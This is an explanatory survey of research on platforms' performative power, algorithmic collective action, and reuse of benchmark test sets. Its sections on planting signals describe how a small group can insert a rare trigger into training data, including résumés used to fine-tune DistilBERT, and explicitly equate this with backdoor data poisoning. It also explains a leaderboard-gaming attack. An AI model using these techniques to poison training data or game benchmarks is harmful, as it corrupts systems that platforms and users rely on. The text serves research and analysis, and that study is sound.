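A single platform's power depends on how much people would lose by going elsewhere. Suppose a recommendation is worth €100 to a video maker, the best alternative is worth €60, and changing a video's length costs €10 a minute. The video maker will then spend at most €40 to please the platform, enough to change the length by four minutes from what he or she would otherwise choose. If the platform switches from favouring short videos to favouring long ones, the video maker might go from four minutes below that length to four minutes above it, so performative power over length is at most eight minutes. It falls to zero if the alternative is also worth €100,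 even though there is only one platform.

A platform rarely reaches this limit with one rule for everybody. If it recommends only videos of at least 12 minutes, people who already make 12-minute videos change nothing, and those who make 5-minute videos don't try to meet the rule, because seven more minutes would cost €70. A platform that sets a separate rule for each person can demand a change that costs that person the full €40. In this model, full personalisation therefore maximises performative power.

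Competition can reduce performative power, *P*, to zero. Suppose two lenders offer the same loan, applicants go to whichever lender sets the lower minimum score, and neither lender may use a rule that loses money. Each lender undercuts the other until both break even. If one then raised its minimum, applicants would go to its rival, whose minimum is unchanged, so they would have no reason to change their scores. Neither lender can lower its minimum, because that would lose money. Neither can therefore change applicants' behaviour, and *P* = 0 for both. The result is similar to Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of identical goods are enough to eliminate profit.

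Real platforms rarely meet these conditions, since their services differ and switching takes effort. People can also bear a burden when performative power is zero. Applicants may still spend money to reach the minimum score that both lenders use, even though neither lender can change that minimum to its advantage.

The researchers also considered a market in which people spread evenly over many companies with the same loss function. As the number of companies grows, each loses its influence, and the market approaches a performatively stable model. If all the companies collude, they have the power of a monopoly and choose the performatively optimal model. In the earlier numerical example, independent companies would end up near 0.667, while a cartel would choose 0.4, where both the loss and the average outcome are lower. If the outcome were income, people would be worse off under the cartel.

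### Users who plant a signal

One user among millions has almost no effect on what a platform's model learns. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues studied data strikes, in which users withhold their data together, and other ways users can use data as leverage. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a mathematical model of how a group's influence depends on its size.

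Let D₀ be the distribution of the users' data before anyone coordinates. A fraction α of the users forms a collective and changes its data by an agreed strategy, which produces the distribution D\*. The company then trains on the mixture

αD\* + (1 − α)D₀.

The model assumes that the members are a random sample of all users, which a real campaign would rarely be.

Suppose a video service trains a program to sort videos by topic, using the topics that uploaders enter, and promotes the videos that the program classifies as educational. Members of the collective add a watermark that viewers cannot see and enter "educational" as the topic, whatever the video is about. They are planting a signal. In general, *g(x)* is the version of an item *x* that carries the signal, and *y*\* is the label the collective wants. Its success S(α) is the probability that the trained classifier *f* gives this label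 to a random item once someone adds the signal, or Pr{*f(g(x))* = *y*\*}. Hardt and colleagues proved that

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] · [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · ξ.

The quantities in the bound are:

- *The size of the collective*, α, as a fraction of all users.
- *The rarity of the signal*, ξ, which is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already carries it. A rare signal has a small ξ.
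- *The strength of the competing label*, Δ. On items that carry the signal, this is the largest gap between the probability of the most common label and that of *y*\* before the collective acts. It is at most 1.
- *The suboptimality of the learner*, ε, which is unrelated to the ε of the retraining theorem. A classifier with ε = 0.1 picks the most likely label according to probabilities that may be off by up to 0.1. The bound requires ε to be below 0.5.

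For a perfect learner, the bound follows from counting. If 10,000 of a million videos belong to the collective, and one in 1,000 of the other 990,000 already has the watermark by coincidence, then 990 videos outside the collective are marked. A perfect classifier gives each version of a marked video the most common label among its examples. The collective can fail on a version only if a competing label leads the collective's label among outsiders by at least the number of examples the collective has of that version. These leads add up to at most 990 over all versions, so the collective fails on at most 990 of its 10,000 examples, which gives a success rate of at least 90.1%.

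The table gives the guaranteed success of a collective of 1%, for which (1 − α)/α is 99.

| Share of ordinary data with the signal, ξ | Strength of the competing label, Δ | Suboptimality of the learner, ε | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 90.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0 | 96.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 87.6% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.4 | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.0% |

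Solving the bound for α gives an upper limit on the critical mass, the smallest collective that can reach a chosen level of success. Against a perfect learner with Δ = 1, a collective that wants 90% success needs at most ξ/(0.1 + ξ) of the users. This is about 9% if the signal occurs in one ordinary item in 100, and about 0.1% if it occurs in one in 10,000. A rarer signal always allows a smaller collective, so no fixed percentage of users is necessary.

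The bound's weak point is ε, which describes the learner's performance only on items with the signal. A company's model may be excellent overall and still ignore a pattern that appears in very few items. In that case ε may be close to 0.5, and the bound guarantees nothing. A collective therefore wants a signal that is rare in ordinary data but easy for the model to learn. The researchers corrected their treatment of imperfect learners after Etienne Gauthier found an error, so older copies of the paper contain a different formula. The old and new formulas agree for a perfect learner.

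### When users cannot change labels

In many systems, users control the features but not the labels. If the service's staff decided which videos are educational, the collective could still plant its signal by marking only those of its videos that already have this label. The guarantee then also depends on *p*, the smallest probability of the desired label for any kind of item. Against a perfect learner it is

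S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*)/(*p*α)] · ξ.

With α = 1%, ξ = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.1, the guaranteed success is 91%, compared with 99% for a collective that can change labels. The result is also less robust, since at the same *p* the general version of the bound gives no guarantee once ε reaches about 0.09.

### Erasing a signal and steering the parameters

A collective may instead want the classifier to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive fact about a person. Let *g(x)* now be a summary of *x* that leaves this information out. The collective succeeds when *f(x)* = *f(g(x))*. To erase the signal, members leave their features alone and replace each label with the most likely label for the summary. Against a perfect learner,

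S(α) ≥ 1 − [2(1 − α)/α] · τ,

where τ is the average over users of the largest change in any label's probability when one sees only the summary instead of the full features.

This guarantee is much weaker for a small collective. If the information shifts the probabilities by 0.05 on average, the formula guarantees 90% success only if at least half of all users take part. A collective of 1% gets the same guarantee only if this average shift, τ, is at most about 0.0005. Erasing a signal is harder than planting one because a planted signal occupies a part of the data that hardly anyone else uses, while erasure has to overcome a pattern in everybody's data.

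Members also need to know the most likely label for each summary, which no single user can observe. They can estimate it by pooling their data, which Hardt and colleagues see as another advantage of organising. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops this idea, using statistical inference to help collectives find better strategies and estimate the quantities that determine their success.

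When a company chooses a model by minimising average loss over a family of models, a collective can aim for particular parameters θ\*. If the loss is convex, parameters inside the permitted range minimise it when the average gradient there is zero, so the members submit data whose gradient at θ\* cancels that of everyone else's data. If outsiders' data have an average gradient of size *a* at θ\*, and the members can produce an opposing gradient of size *b*, the collective needs a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the users.

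Suppose the company's model is the average of the numbers that users report, which lie between 0 and 100 and average 50. A collective wants to raise the result to 51. The outsiders' numbers are on average 1 below that target, and a member who reports 100 is 49 above it, so the collective needs 1/(1 + 49), or 2%, of the users. A collective of 1% could reach only 50.5. Unlike planting a signal, this strategy gets harder as the target moves further from what the ordinary data support.

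Neural networks usually have a non-convex loss, but a collective can still steer training to a chosen model if it can adjust its data at every training step and if there is a path to that model along which the outsiders' data never produce large gradients.

### The learning algorithm and privacy

The bounds describe the company's learner with a single number, ε. In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) object that real classifiers seldom behave like optimal ones, and that their biases depend on the training algorithm. One algorithm they study is distributionally robust optimisation, which tries to improve performance on the group for which the model does worst, instead of average performance.

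Such an algorithm may give some examples more weight than others, which changes a collective's effective size. If it gave each of the collective's examples five times the normal weight, a collective of 1% would count as one of 4.8%. In the case with 90.1% guaranteed success, the guarantee would rise to 98%. The algorithm could instead give the extra weight to the outsiders whose items happen to carry the signal, which would make the collective weaker.

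*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies a more direct conflict, between protecting each user's data and letting users influence a model together. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's record can change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^κ, where a smaller κ means stronger privacy. For *k* people acting together, the factor is at most e^(*k*κ). With κ = 0.01, 100 people could raise a 1% chance of their desired result to at most 2.7%. With 1,000 people, the factor exceeds 20,000, which is too large to constrain them. The limit therefore depends on the number of people in the collective, not on their share of the users.

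### Several collectives at once

Campaigns rarely consist of one disciplined group. *Sync or Sink* (2025) argues that poor coordination and competing groups are versions of the same problem, because in both cases the company's data come from several distributions instead of two. If a fifth of the members in the 90.1% case get the watermark wrong, only 0.8% of users send the intended signal, and the guarantee falls to 87.6%.

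Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the bound for planting a signal to any number of groups. Against a perfect learner, a collective that makes up a fraction α of the users succeeds with probability at least

1 − [(1 − A)/α] · Δξ − (R/α) · ω,

where A is the share of users in all the collectives together, and R is the share in collectives that want a different label. The overlap ω is the largest share of any other collective's data that also carries this collective's signal.

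With ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, a collective of 1% of users has a guarantee of about 90%. If a second collective of the same size wants a different label and a fifth of its data carries the first collective's signal, the guarantee drops to 70%. With the same overlap, a rival with 5% of users removes the guarantee entirely. Overlap doesn't lower the guarantee when both groups want the same label, but the extended bound doesn't rise when they cooperate fully. Two groups of 1% with the same signal and label amount to a single collective of 2%, which has a guarantee of 95% under the original theorem but only 90% under the extended bound.

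Battiloro and colleagues also measure a movement's overall success, both by the success of its least successful group and by an average weighted by group size. A large group can raise the average while ruining a small group's chances. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) studies the same setting statistically.

### What members gain

The desired label is useful only if it changes what happens to people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connected the two theories with a simple model of revenue. An item earns a baseline amount, plus *b* if the platform's classifier selects it for promotion, plus random noise. If the planted signal leaves the baseline unchanged, the collective's average revenue exceeds the average baseline by at least S(α) · *b*. When ξ is at most half of α, the original theorem guarantees success of at least one half against a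 perfect learner, so the excess is at least *b*/2.

The amount *b* measures performativity, because it is how much the platform's prediction changes revenue. For a platform that currently promotes nothing and could promote everything, *b* is also its performative power over revenue. Collective action therefore pays best on the platforms that have the most power over their users. If promotion doesn't change revenue, a collective earns nothing even if it controls the classifier perfectly.

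The result overstates the benefit of organising because it compares members with people who receive no promotion. If promotion is worth €200 and the collective succeeds 90% of the time, the formula gives a benefit of €180 per member. But if the platform would have promoted 30% of their items anyway, the collective adds only €120. The model also assumes that *b* stays the same however many items the platform promotes, which fails if the items compete for the same places on a screen.

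Once the classifier has learned the watermark, anybody who knows about it can add it and receive the €200, including people who contributed nothing to training. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups struggle to organise when people can enjoy a shared benefit without helping to produce it, and *Crowding Out The Noise* notes that later studies of algorithmic collective action have run into the same problem. If outsiders add the watermark but enter other topics, their videos also weaken the association the next time the company trains the classifier. A campaign could keep its signal secret from outsiders, but recruiting members would then be harder. When a campaign erases a signal instead, secrecy can't exclude outsiders from the benefit, because the new model treats them the same as members.

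### The comparison with data poisoning

Computer security researchers call the planting strategy a backdoor attack, which is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker inserts training examples that combine a hidden trigger with a chosen label, and the trained model then gives that label to anything that contains the trigger. The strategy for steering parameters also resembles a known attack, one that counters other users' gradients.

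Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the technical connection to data poisoning but call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, users and companies have different objectives, and users legitimately pursue their own by deciding together what data to share. They add that poisoning research mostly concerns attacks that make a model perform worse, whereas a collective wants a particular outcome for its members. They place their work alongside a few studies that question why security researchers usually take the institution's side.

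The mathematics partly supports this answer. If the learner is perfect, planting a signal changes its predictions only for items that carry the signal, so the harm to outsiders' predictions is confined to the small share ξ whose items carry it by coincidence. But backdoor attacks have the same property, which makes them hard to detect. The bound does not distinguish freelancers who want fair pay from fraudsters who want their advertisements classified as news, because that distinction depends on who is acting, what they want and who is harmed, which the theorem does not include.

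Outsiders can lose even when the model classifies their own items correctly. If a platform has ten places at the top of a page and fills six with watermarked videos, six other videos lose their places. The theory also assumes that the company trains on whatever data it receives. In practice, a company might search its data for rare features strongly tied to one label and remove them. This filter would block workers' campaigns as well as fraud.

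## Experiments with résumés, search engines, playlists and gig platforms

The theory of performative power and collective action contains quantities that must be measured empirically, such as how many clicks a search result loses when it moves down the page, or how many people a campaign needs before a real language model learns its signal. Researchers in Tübingen and their co-authors have estimated some of these quantities in four studies.

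Only the study of search engines is a field experiment. The researchers changed what people saw on a live service and compared their reactions, which can establish cause and effect for those people. For résumés and playlists, they trained real models on real data but altered the data themselves instead of recruiting users to do it. These simulations can show what a model learns from a campaign, but not whether people would join it or how a company would respond. The study of delivery drivers uses a mathematical model of a platform, so its results hold only if real platforms work as the model assumes.

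### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and had displayed its own products in an eye-catching box. Google appealed, arguing partly that the Commission's data analysis contained methodological errors, and lost its final appeal at the EU's Court of Justice in 2024.

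The number of visitors a search engine can redirect in this way is a measure of its performative power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) studied this power in an experiment on Google and Bing, reported in *An engine not a camera*. Gabriele Carovano works for the Italian Competition Authority, but the paper does not represent the authority's views. The researchers wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter and asked people they knew to install it. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, rearranged the results and revealed them. This took about 40 milliseconds, and nobody in a test round seemed to notice the changes.

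The design assumes that how results are arranged in one search does not affect behaviour in later ones, so the researchers kept the changes small. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. Participants who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The researchers also discarded each participant's first four days of data, when people might act differently because they know they are in a study. Powermeter recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites.

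Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. The table shows what share of its clicks a Google result lost under each change. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google displayed a Shopping box. Powermeter could hide content but not add any, so the researchers worked out the effect of adding a box or advertisements by comparing pages with and without them.

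| Change to the page | Result affected | Share of clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first and second results | First | 44% |
| Swap the first and third results | First | About 63% |
| Swap the second and third results | Second | 39% |
| Add the box | First | 23% |
| Add the box and advertisements | First | 44% |
| Swap the first two results and add the box | First | 53% |
| Swap the first two results and add the box and advertisements | First | 66% |

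The top result normally received 43% of clicks, but only 24% when it was moved down one place. The estimates for the box are less certain because searches with the box made up only 3.2% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over seven arrangements. The effect of a swap seemed even larger on Bing, but the researchers had only about 600 searches there, so they advise caution.

Under every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks. If a search engine had ranked results by clicks, its own data would therefore have confirmed almost any of these orders, much as happens with a performatively stable model. But Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when Powermeter put them there, so Google's order also reflects what people are looking for.

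Each of these effects gives a lower bound on performative power. Swapping the first and third results reduced the probability of a click on the top result by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over those clicks is at least 0.27 for this group of searches. Hardt and colleagues' earlier paper, *Performative Power*, relied on another team's observational data on search advertisements for such a bound. In those data, showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second brought 0.0048 more clicks per display, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average.

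For competition law, the relevant quantity is the share of a rival's visitors that Google can divert. Suppose a price comparison site gets 80% of its visitors through Google, which is close to the highest figure in the Commission's decision. Suppose also that 70% of those visitors arrive while the site is among the top two results. The experiment suggests the first result can lose 66% of its clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume the second result would lose a fifth less, about 53%, and cautiously use this lower figure for both. Google could then divert 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

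The 66% includes the effect of ordinary advertisements, whereas the Commission's case concerned the box and the demotion of rivals. The same calculation gives about 24% if it uses the 53% for the box and a swap. But Google often demoted its rivals by more than one place, which would raise the figure. A court would still have to decide how much diverted traffic harms competition.

The 85 participants were also a convenience sample and cannot represent Europe's search users. The finding is more credible because the Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data when a search result moved down two places. The experiment also measures only immediate reactions, since Powermeter chose a new arrangement for each search. If a search engine demoted a site permanently, some regular customers might learn to visit it directly, while others might forget that it exists.

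### Planting a signal in résumés

The success bounds for collective action predict that a tiny group can plant a signal in a classifier if the signal is rare and the classifier is good. Hardt and colleagues tested this prediction in the 2023 paper that introduced the bounds, using 29,783 résumés from a large platform for freelancers. The classifier had to identify which of ten computing skills, such as web development, a freelancer has from their résumé. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of the résumés and tested it on the rest. They repeated the training more than 2,000 times under different conditions.

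The signal was an unusual small dash that appeared in none of the original résumés. Members of the simulated collective inserted it after every 20th word. After the model was trained, the researchers put the dash into every test résumé and counted how often the model listed the skill the collective wanted.

When members could change both the text and the skill label of their résumés, the collective controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, the collective needed to add the dash to about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, or about 275 résumés for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. The software developer result is less impressive because half of all résumés have that label, so an accurate model would often list it anyway.

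Without control over labels, the collective could not reliably make its skill the model's top prediction. The theory suggests this is because some résumés leave almost no doubt that another skill is the right one. To test this, the researchers gave a random part of the training data random labels, so that no résumé pointed to one skill with near certainty. Even a small amount of this noise made the text-only strategy much more successful. Collectives did worse when the researchers stopped training early, which is consistent with the prediction that a poorer learner is harder to steer. Changing the spacing of the dashes from every 10th word to every 50th made little difference.

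These checks are the strongest part of the study, because the researchers changed one condition at a time and success changed as the theory predicts. The percentages are harder to apply to a real platform. On a platform with ten million résumés, 0.5% would be 50,000 people. The necessary number might be much smaller, since Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum proved in 2021 that a fixed number of altered examples can plant a signal in a two-class problem if the model can memorise enough.

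### Promoting a song through playlists

A music service's recommendations are harder to steer, because fans control only their own playlists, not a label for the song the service should recommend. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked whether fans could still promote a new song by adding it to their playlists at the right place. They used a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest songs to continue a playlist. Since Deezer's training data were not available, they trained the model on playlists that American Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017.

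The researchers used 980,000 of the dataset's million playlists for training and split the rest between validation and testing. In each simulation, they drew a random group of playlists and inserted the new song once into each. The trained model then received the first one to ten songs of each test playlist and recommended songs to come next. Amplification is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the new song, divided by the share of playlists that the collective changed. A value of 1 means the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data.

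Position matters because the model learns which songs tend to follow which others and recommends only the few best matches. A song just below the cut-off gets no recommendations at all. If fans scatter it at random, it gains a weak connection to many songs and a strong one to none. The researchers therefore tried two ways of concentrating the effort:

- *Following rare songs.* Each fan places the new song directly after the least common song in the playlist. Nearly half of all tracks in the data occur only once, so a single placement can outweigh everything else the model knows about what follows such a track.
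- *Preceding popular songs.* Fans find the most frequent song across their playlists and place the new song directly before it. They then repeat this with the playlists that don't contain that song. This builds a strong connection to many similar musical contexts, but it takes a larger group.

The table compares random placement with the rare-song strategy. The last column multiplies the strategy's amplification by the size of the collective.

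| Playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after a rare song | Test playlists that get the song (rare-song strategy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Putting the song at a fixed place in every playlist, such as first or fourth, had almost no effect. The popular-song strategy began to work when the collective controlled about 0.1% of playlists and reached an amplification of 10 at about 2%. The highest amplification in the study was about 25, and some collectives reached it with as few as 60 playlists. Their song received about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song equally common in the training data. Even so, an amplification of 25 from 60 playlists means that the model recommends the song for only about 15 playlists in 10,000.

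To use the rare-song strategy, fans need to know which songs are rare in the whole training set. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used Spotify's public stream counts from 2024 as a substitute, although the playlists were at least seven years older. A collective with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and one with 0.1% achieved about half.

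Each recommendation the new song gains displaces another song. When the collective controlled 1% of the playlists, these losses were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, and no other song's number of recommendations changed nearly as much as the promoted song's. The effect on listeners was also small. Even when collectives controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a relevant song, meaning one that appears in the hidden remainder of the test playlist. Members of the collective received recommendations as good as before.

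The researchers illustrate the possible benefit with an artist who earns $40 from 10,000 streams. An amplification of 25 would raise that to $1,000. This assumes that streams rise in proportion to recommendations, and the study did not measure listening. The simulated fans were also a random sample of users, while one musician's real fans probably have similar tastes. Their playlists would cover fewer musical contexts, so the song might not reach listeners with other tastes. The method works for anyone with enough playlists, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that a star with many fans, or one person who controls many accounts, could use it to worsen the existing inequality. In their data, 10% of artists already receive 80% of all recommendations.

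### Declining low-paid deliveries

Some platforms follow a fixed rule instead of a trained model, which leaves workers with fewer ways to influence them. In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They had noticed that when a driver declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another driver for slightly more money, so they urged everyone to decline orders that paid less than $7. If only one driver does this, the higher pay goes to someone else. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) built a mathematical model to find out when a driver benefits from joining.

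In the model, one order arrives every minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle driver. If the driver declines, the platform raises the pay by $0.25 and offers the order to a random idle driver again, possibly the same one. Members of the collective decline offers below $7, while other drivers accept any offer. Pay for a delivery starts at $4, and each delivery takes 30 minutes and costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and maintenance. The researchers took these values from news reports, driver forums, tax guidance and a survey with over 200 records of DoorDash deliveries. They found no data on how many orders arrive per hour, so the rate of one per minute is a guess.

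Pay rises from $4 to $7 after twelve refusals. A member therefore gets an order only if 13 offers in a row go to members. This happens for about one order in four if members make up 90% of the idle drivers, and for one in 8,192 if they make up 50%.

Success therefore depends on how many drivers are waiting. An order arrives every minute and takes 30 minutes, so 30 drivers can serve every order. With 30 drivers or fewer, at most one is idle at a time, and that driver receives every offer until accepting one. A member can then wait for $7 without risk. The table gives approximate hourly incomes after costs, calculated from the model's formulas and the values above.

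| Drivers | Members among them | Income without a campaign | Income of members | Income of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $0.80 |
| 45 | 40 | $0.53 | $4.30 | $3.20 |
| 60 | 30 | $0.40 | $0.90 | $2.30 |

Sigg and colleagues proved that a collective of any size raises the average income of all drivers by refusing jobs. But when there are too many drivers, outsiders can gain more than members because they collect the raises that members' refusals produce. Joining then pays only if the collective is large and the surplus of drivers is small.

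This is a more severe form of free riding than the one in the 2023 paper. There, Hardt and colleagues assumed that a collective gives each member a benefit *S*, that joining has a cost *c*, and that outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit, with γ at most 1. Joining is worthwhile if *S* − *c* > γ*S*, or *S* > *c*/(1 − γ). Once a collective is large enough for this to hold, everyone has a reason to join and the collective sustains itself. In the case with 60 drivers, outsiders gain $1.90 an hour and members only $0.50, so γ is almost 4 and joining would not be worthwhile even if *c* were zero.

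Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers organise in shifts. If the 60 drivers took turns so that only 30 were on the road at a time, each would earn $6.80 per hour worked. Drivers would have to keep to the schedule even though an extra hour on the road pays well, and drivers outside the group would have to stay away too.

The model also assumes that declining an offer takes no time, that customers wait however often drivers decline, and that the company keeps raising its offers. A real company could penalise drivers who decline too often or stop raising its offers, and in either case the result about average income would no longer hold. The study therefore explains why a shortage of drivers makes a campaign stronger, but it cannot show how much members of #DeclineNow earned from the campaign.

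### Real campaigns and later tests

Sigg and colleagues collected 30 documented cases of people trying to influence algorithms together. Some Uber drivers log out at the same time to create an artificial shortage, then log back in when the app raises prices. A group of fan fiction writers published absurd stories to spoil the data that AI companies collect from fan fiction websites. Reports like these have no comparison group, so they can't show how much a campaign changed an algorithm's output.

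Researchers have since looked at what makes campaigns difficult. *Sync or Sink* cites two 2025 studies of efforts to influence online marketplaces, where organisers have to coordinate people who use different devices and teach them how to act on the platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group wants a classifier to give one class of items a positive label, while a second group wants a negative label for another class. It compares each group's success with its success when acting alone. Errors and rival groups can weaken a campaign, so the single disciplined collectives in the résumé and playlist studies are a favourable case. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* cites a simulation of gig platforms from a 2025 workshop on algorithmic collective action at the machine learning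 conference NeurIPS.

None of the four Tübingen studies or these follow-ups shows a collective changing a live commercial model under controlled conditions. The search engine study is a controlled experiment on a live service, but it measures the platform's influence on users. A similar experiment on collective action might not need a company's cooperation. Fans could randomly choose some of several similar new songs, add only those to their playlists, and compare how often the service recommends each song after it next retrains its model.

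## Mathematical results on reused, mislabelled and changing test sets

The holdout guarantee assumes that nobody used the test results to choose a model. Developers break this assumption when they build each new model on the one that scored highest.

### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a test set consists of *n* independent draws from the population of interest, and a developer fixed a model before seeing any results on them. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then implies that the test error differs from the true risk by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). With 10,000 items, the test error is within 1.4 percentage points of the risk with at least 95% confidence.

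For *k* models, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound. If δ is the permitted probability of failure, the error bar for all *k* models together is

ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)).

With 10,000 test items and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. A test set of this size could therefore serve a whole research community for decades if everyone chose their models before seeing any test results.

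### Combining lucky guesses

Blum and Hardt described a simple attack that breaks the guarantee. A competitor who knows nothing about the task submits *k* random lists of yes-or-no answers and sees the score of each. The competitor keeps the lists that scored above 50% and then submits the majority answer among them for each item.

Each list that scored above 50% contains a little information about the hidden labels. With 10,000 items, such a list agrees with any given label about 50.4% of the time. A majority vote over these lists combines their small advantages. After 1,000 random submissions, the vote scores about 57%, while the best single list would score only about 51.6%. After 10,000 submissions, the vote scores about 71%, but it is still right only half the time on new items.

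The attack generally inflates the score by order √(*k*/*n*), while the error for models fixed in advance grows only like √((log *k*)/*n*). Researchers use the term adaptive overfitting when earlier scores shape later submissions in this way.

The competition host Kaggle rounds scores to about five decimal places, but the attack still works because it needs scores accurate only to about 1/√*n*. Kaggle also limits how often competitors can submit and bases the final ranking on a separate part of the test data. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack strongly inflated the score on the 4,000 labels used for the public leaderboard, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%.

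### The Ladder and other explanations

Researchers worked on the problem of reused test sets for years before the Tübingen department existed. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) presents joint work with Cynthia Dwork and others on data analysis in general. Their methods add noise to the answers an analyst receives from the holdout data, which in the worst case allows quadratically more questions than the standard method.

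Blum and Hardt's remedy was a leaderboard algorithm called the Ladder. It reveals a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

This works because it limits what the competitor can learn. With exact scores, each submission can receive any of thousands of replies, and the competitor can respond differently to each. Under the Ladder, the reported score can improve at most about 1/η times, and in all other rounds the competitor learns only that there was no sufficient improvement. There are then few enough possible histories to list every model the competitor might submit. That list is fixed before anyone draws the test set, so the ordinary bound applies to every model on it at once.

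The error in the best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever the competitor does. This bound hardly grows with the number of submissions, but it is large even when there are few. For 10,000 items, even with the best choice of η, the theorem guarantees an error of no more than about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. The Ladder did much better than this guarantee in the simulated attack, where the inflation was no larger than chance would produce among *k* random lists.

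Competitors can weaken the guarantee by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given error bound grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) introduces another leaderboard algorithm and an attack that it withstands better than older algorithms do.

Real competitors seem to do much less damage than the attack. Blum and Hardt ran the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and got nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's. The differences between public and final scores were no larger than random variation would explain. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

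One possible explanation is that researchers behave as if the Ladder were in use. If they check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test labels.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues proposed that models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. Testing a model that closely resembles an earlier one is almost like repeating a test, so it adds little risk of a misleading score. For a test set of 50,000 images, the ordinary bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to have scores within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises this number about fourfold.

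Mania and colleagues list further explanations from other researchers. Tijana Zrnic and Hardt obtained better guarantees for analysts who make limited use of much earlier results. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues gave evidence that having many classes makes overfitting harder. These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the result.

None of these results helps when developers can see the test labels. The theory assumes that developers learn about the labels only through scores, but many benchmarks have public test sets. A language model trained on the answers can overfit without any feedback from a leaderboard. The Ladder also requires an organiser to keep the labels secret and control every score, which is impossible once a developer can run the test privately. The Kaggle evidence comes from competitions with hidden labels, so it is of little use for judging models that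 may have seen them.

### One label on more items

Test labels can also be wrong. Benchmark designers often ask several people to label each item and use the majority answer. ImageNet's labels came from several crowdworkers per image. Some researchers recommend expert labels for test sets. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that to find the better of two classifiers, collecting one label each for more items is usually more efficient than collecting several labels each for fewer items.

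According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ImageNot experiment inspired this work because model rankings had held despite that dataset's noisy labels.

Suppose a designer can buy *k* labels. If each item gets *m* labels, where *m* is odd, the test set has *k*/*m* items. Each label is correct with probability *q* > 1/2. The worse of two classifiers has accuracy *p* and the better one has accuracy *p* + ε. The designer picks the classifier that agrees with more of the test labels.

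Only items on which the two classifiers disagree affect the comparison. On each of these, exactly one classifier matches the label and scores a point. If errors are independent, the better classifier's expected lead per test item is (2*q* − 1)ε, where *q* is the probability that a label is correct and ε is the difference in the classifiers' accuracy. Taking a majority vote over several labels per item raises *q* and therefore the expected lead, but a fixed number of labels then covers fewer items, so chance has more effect on the result.

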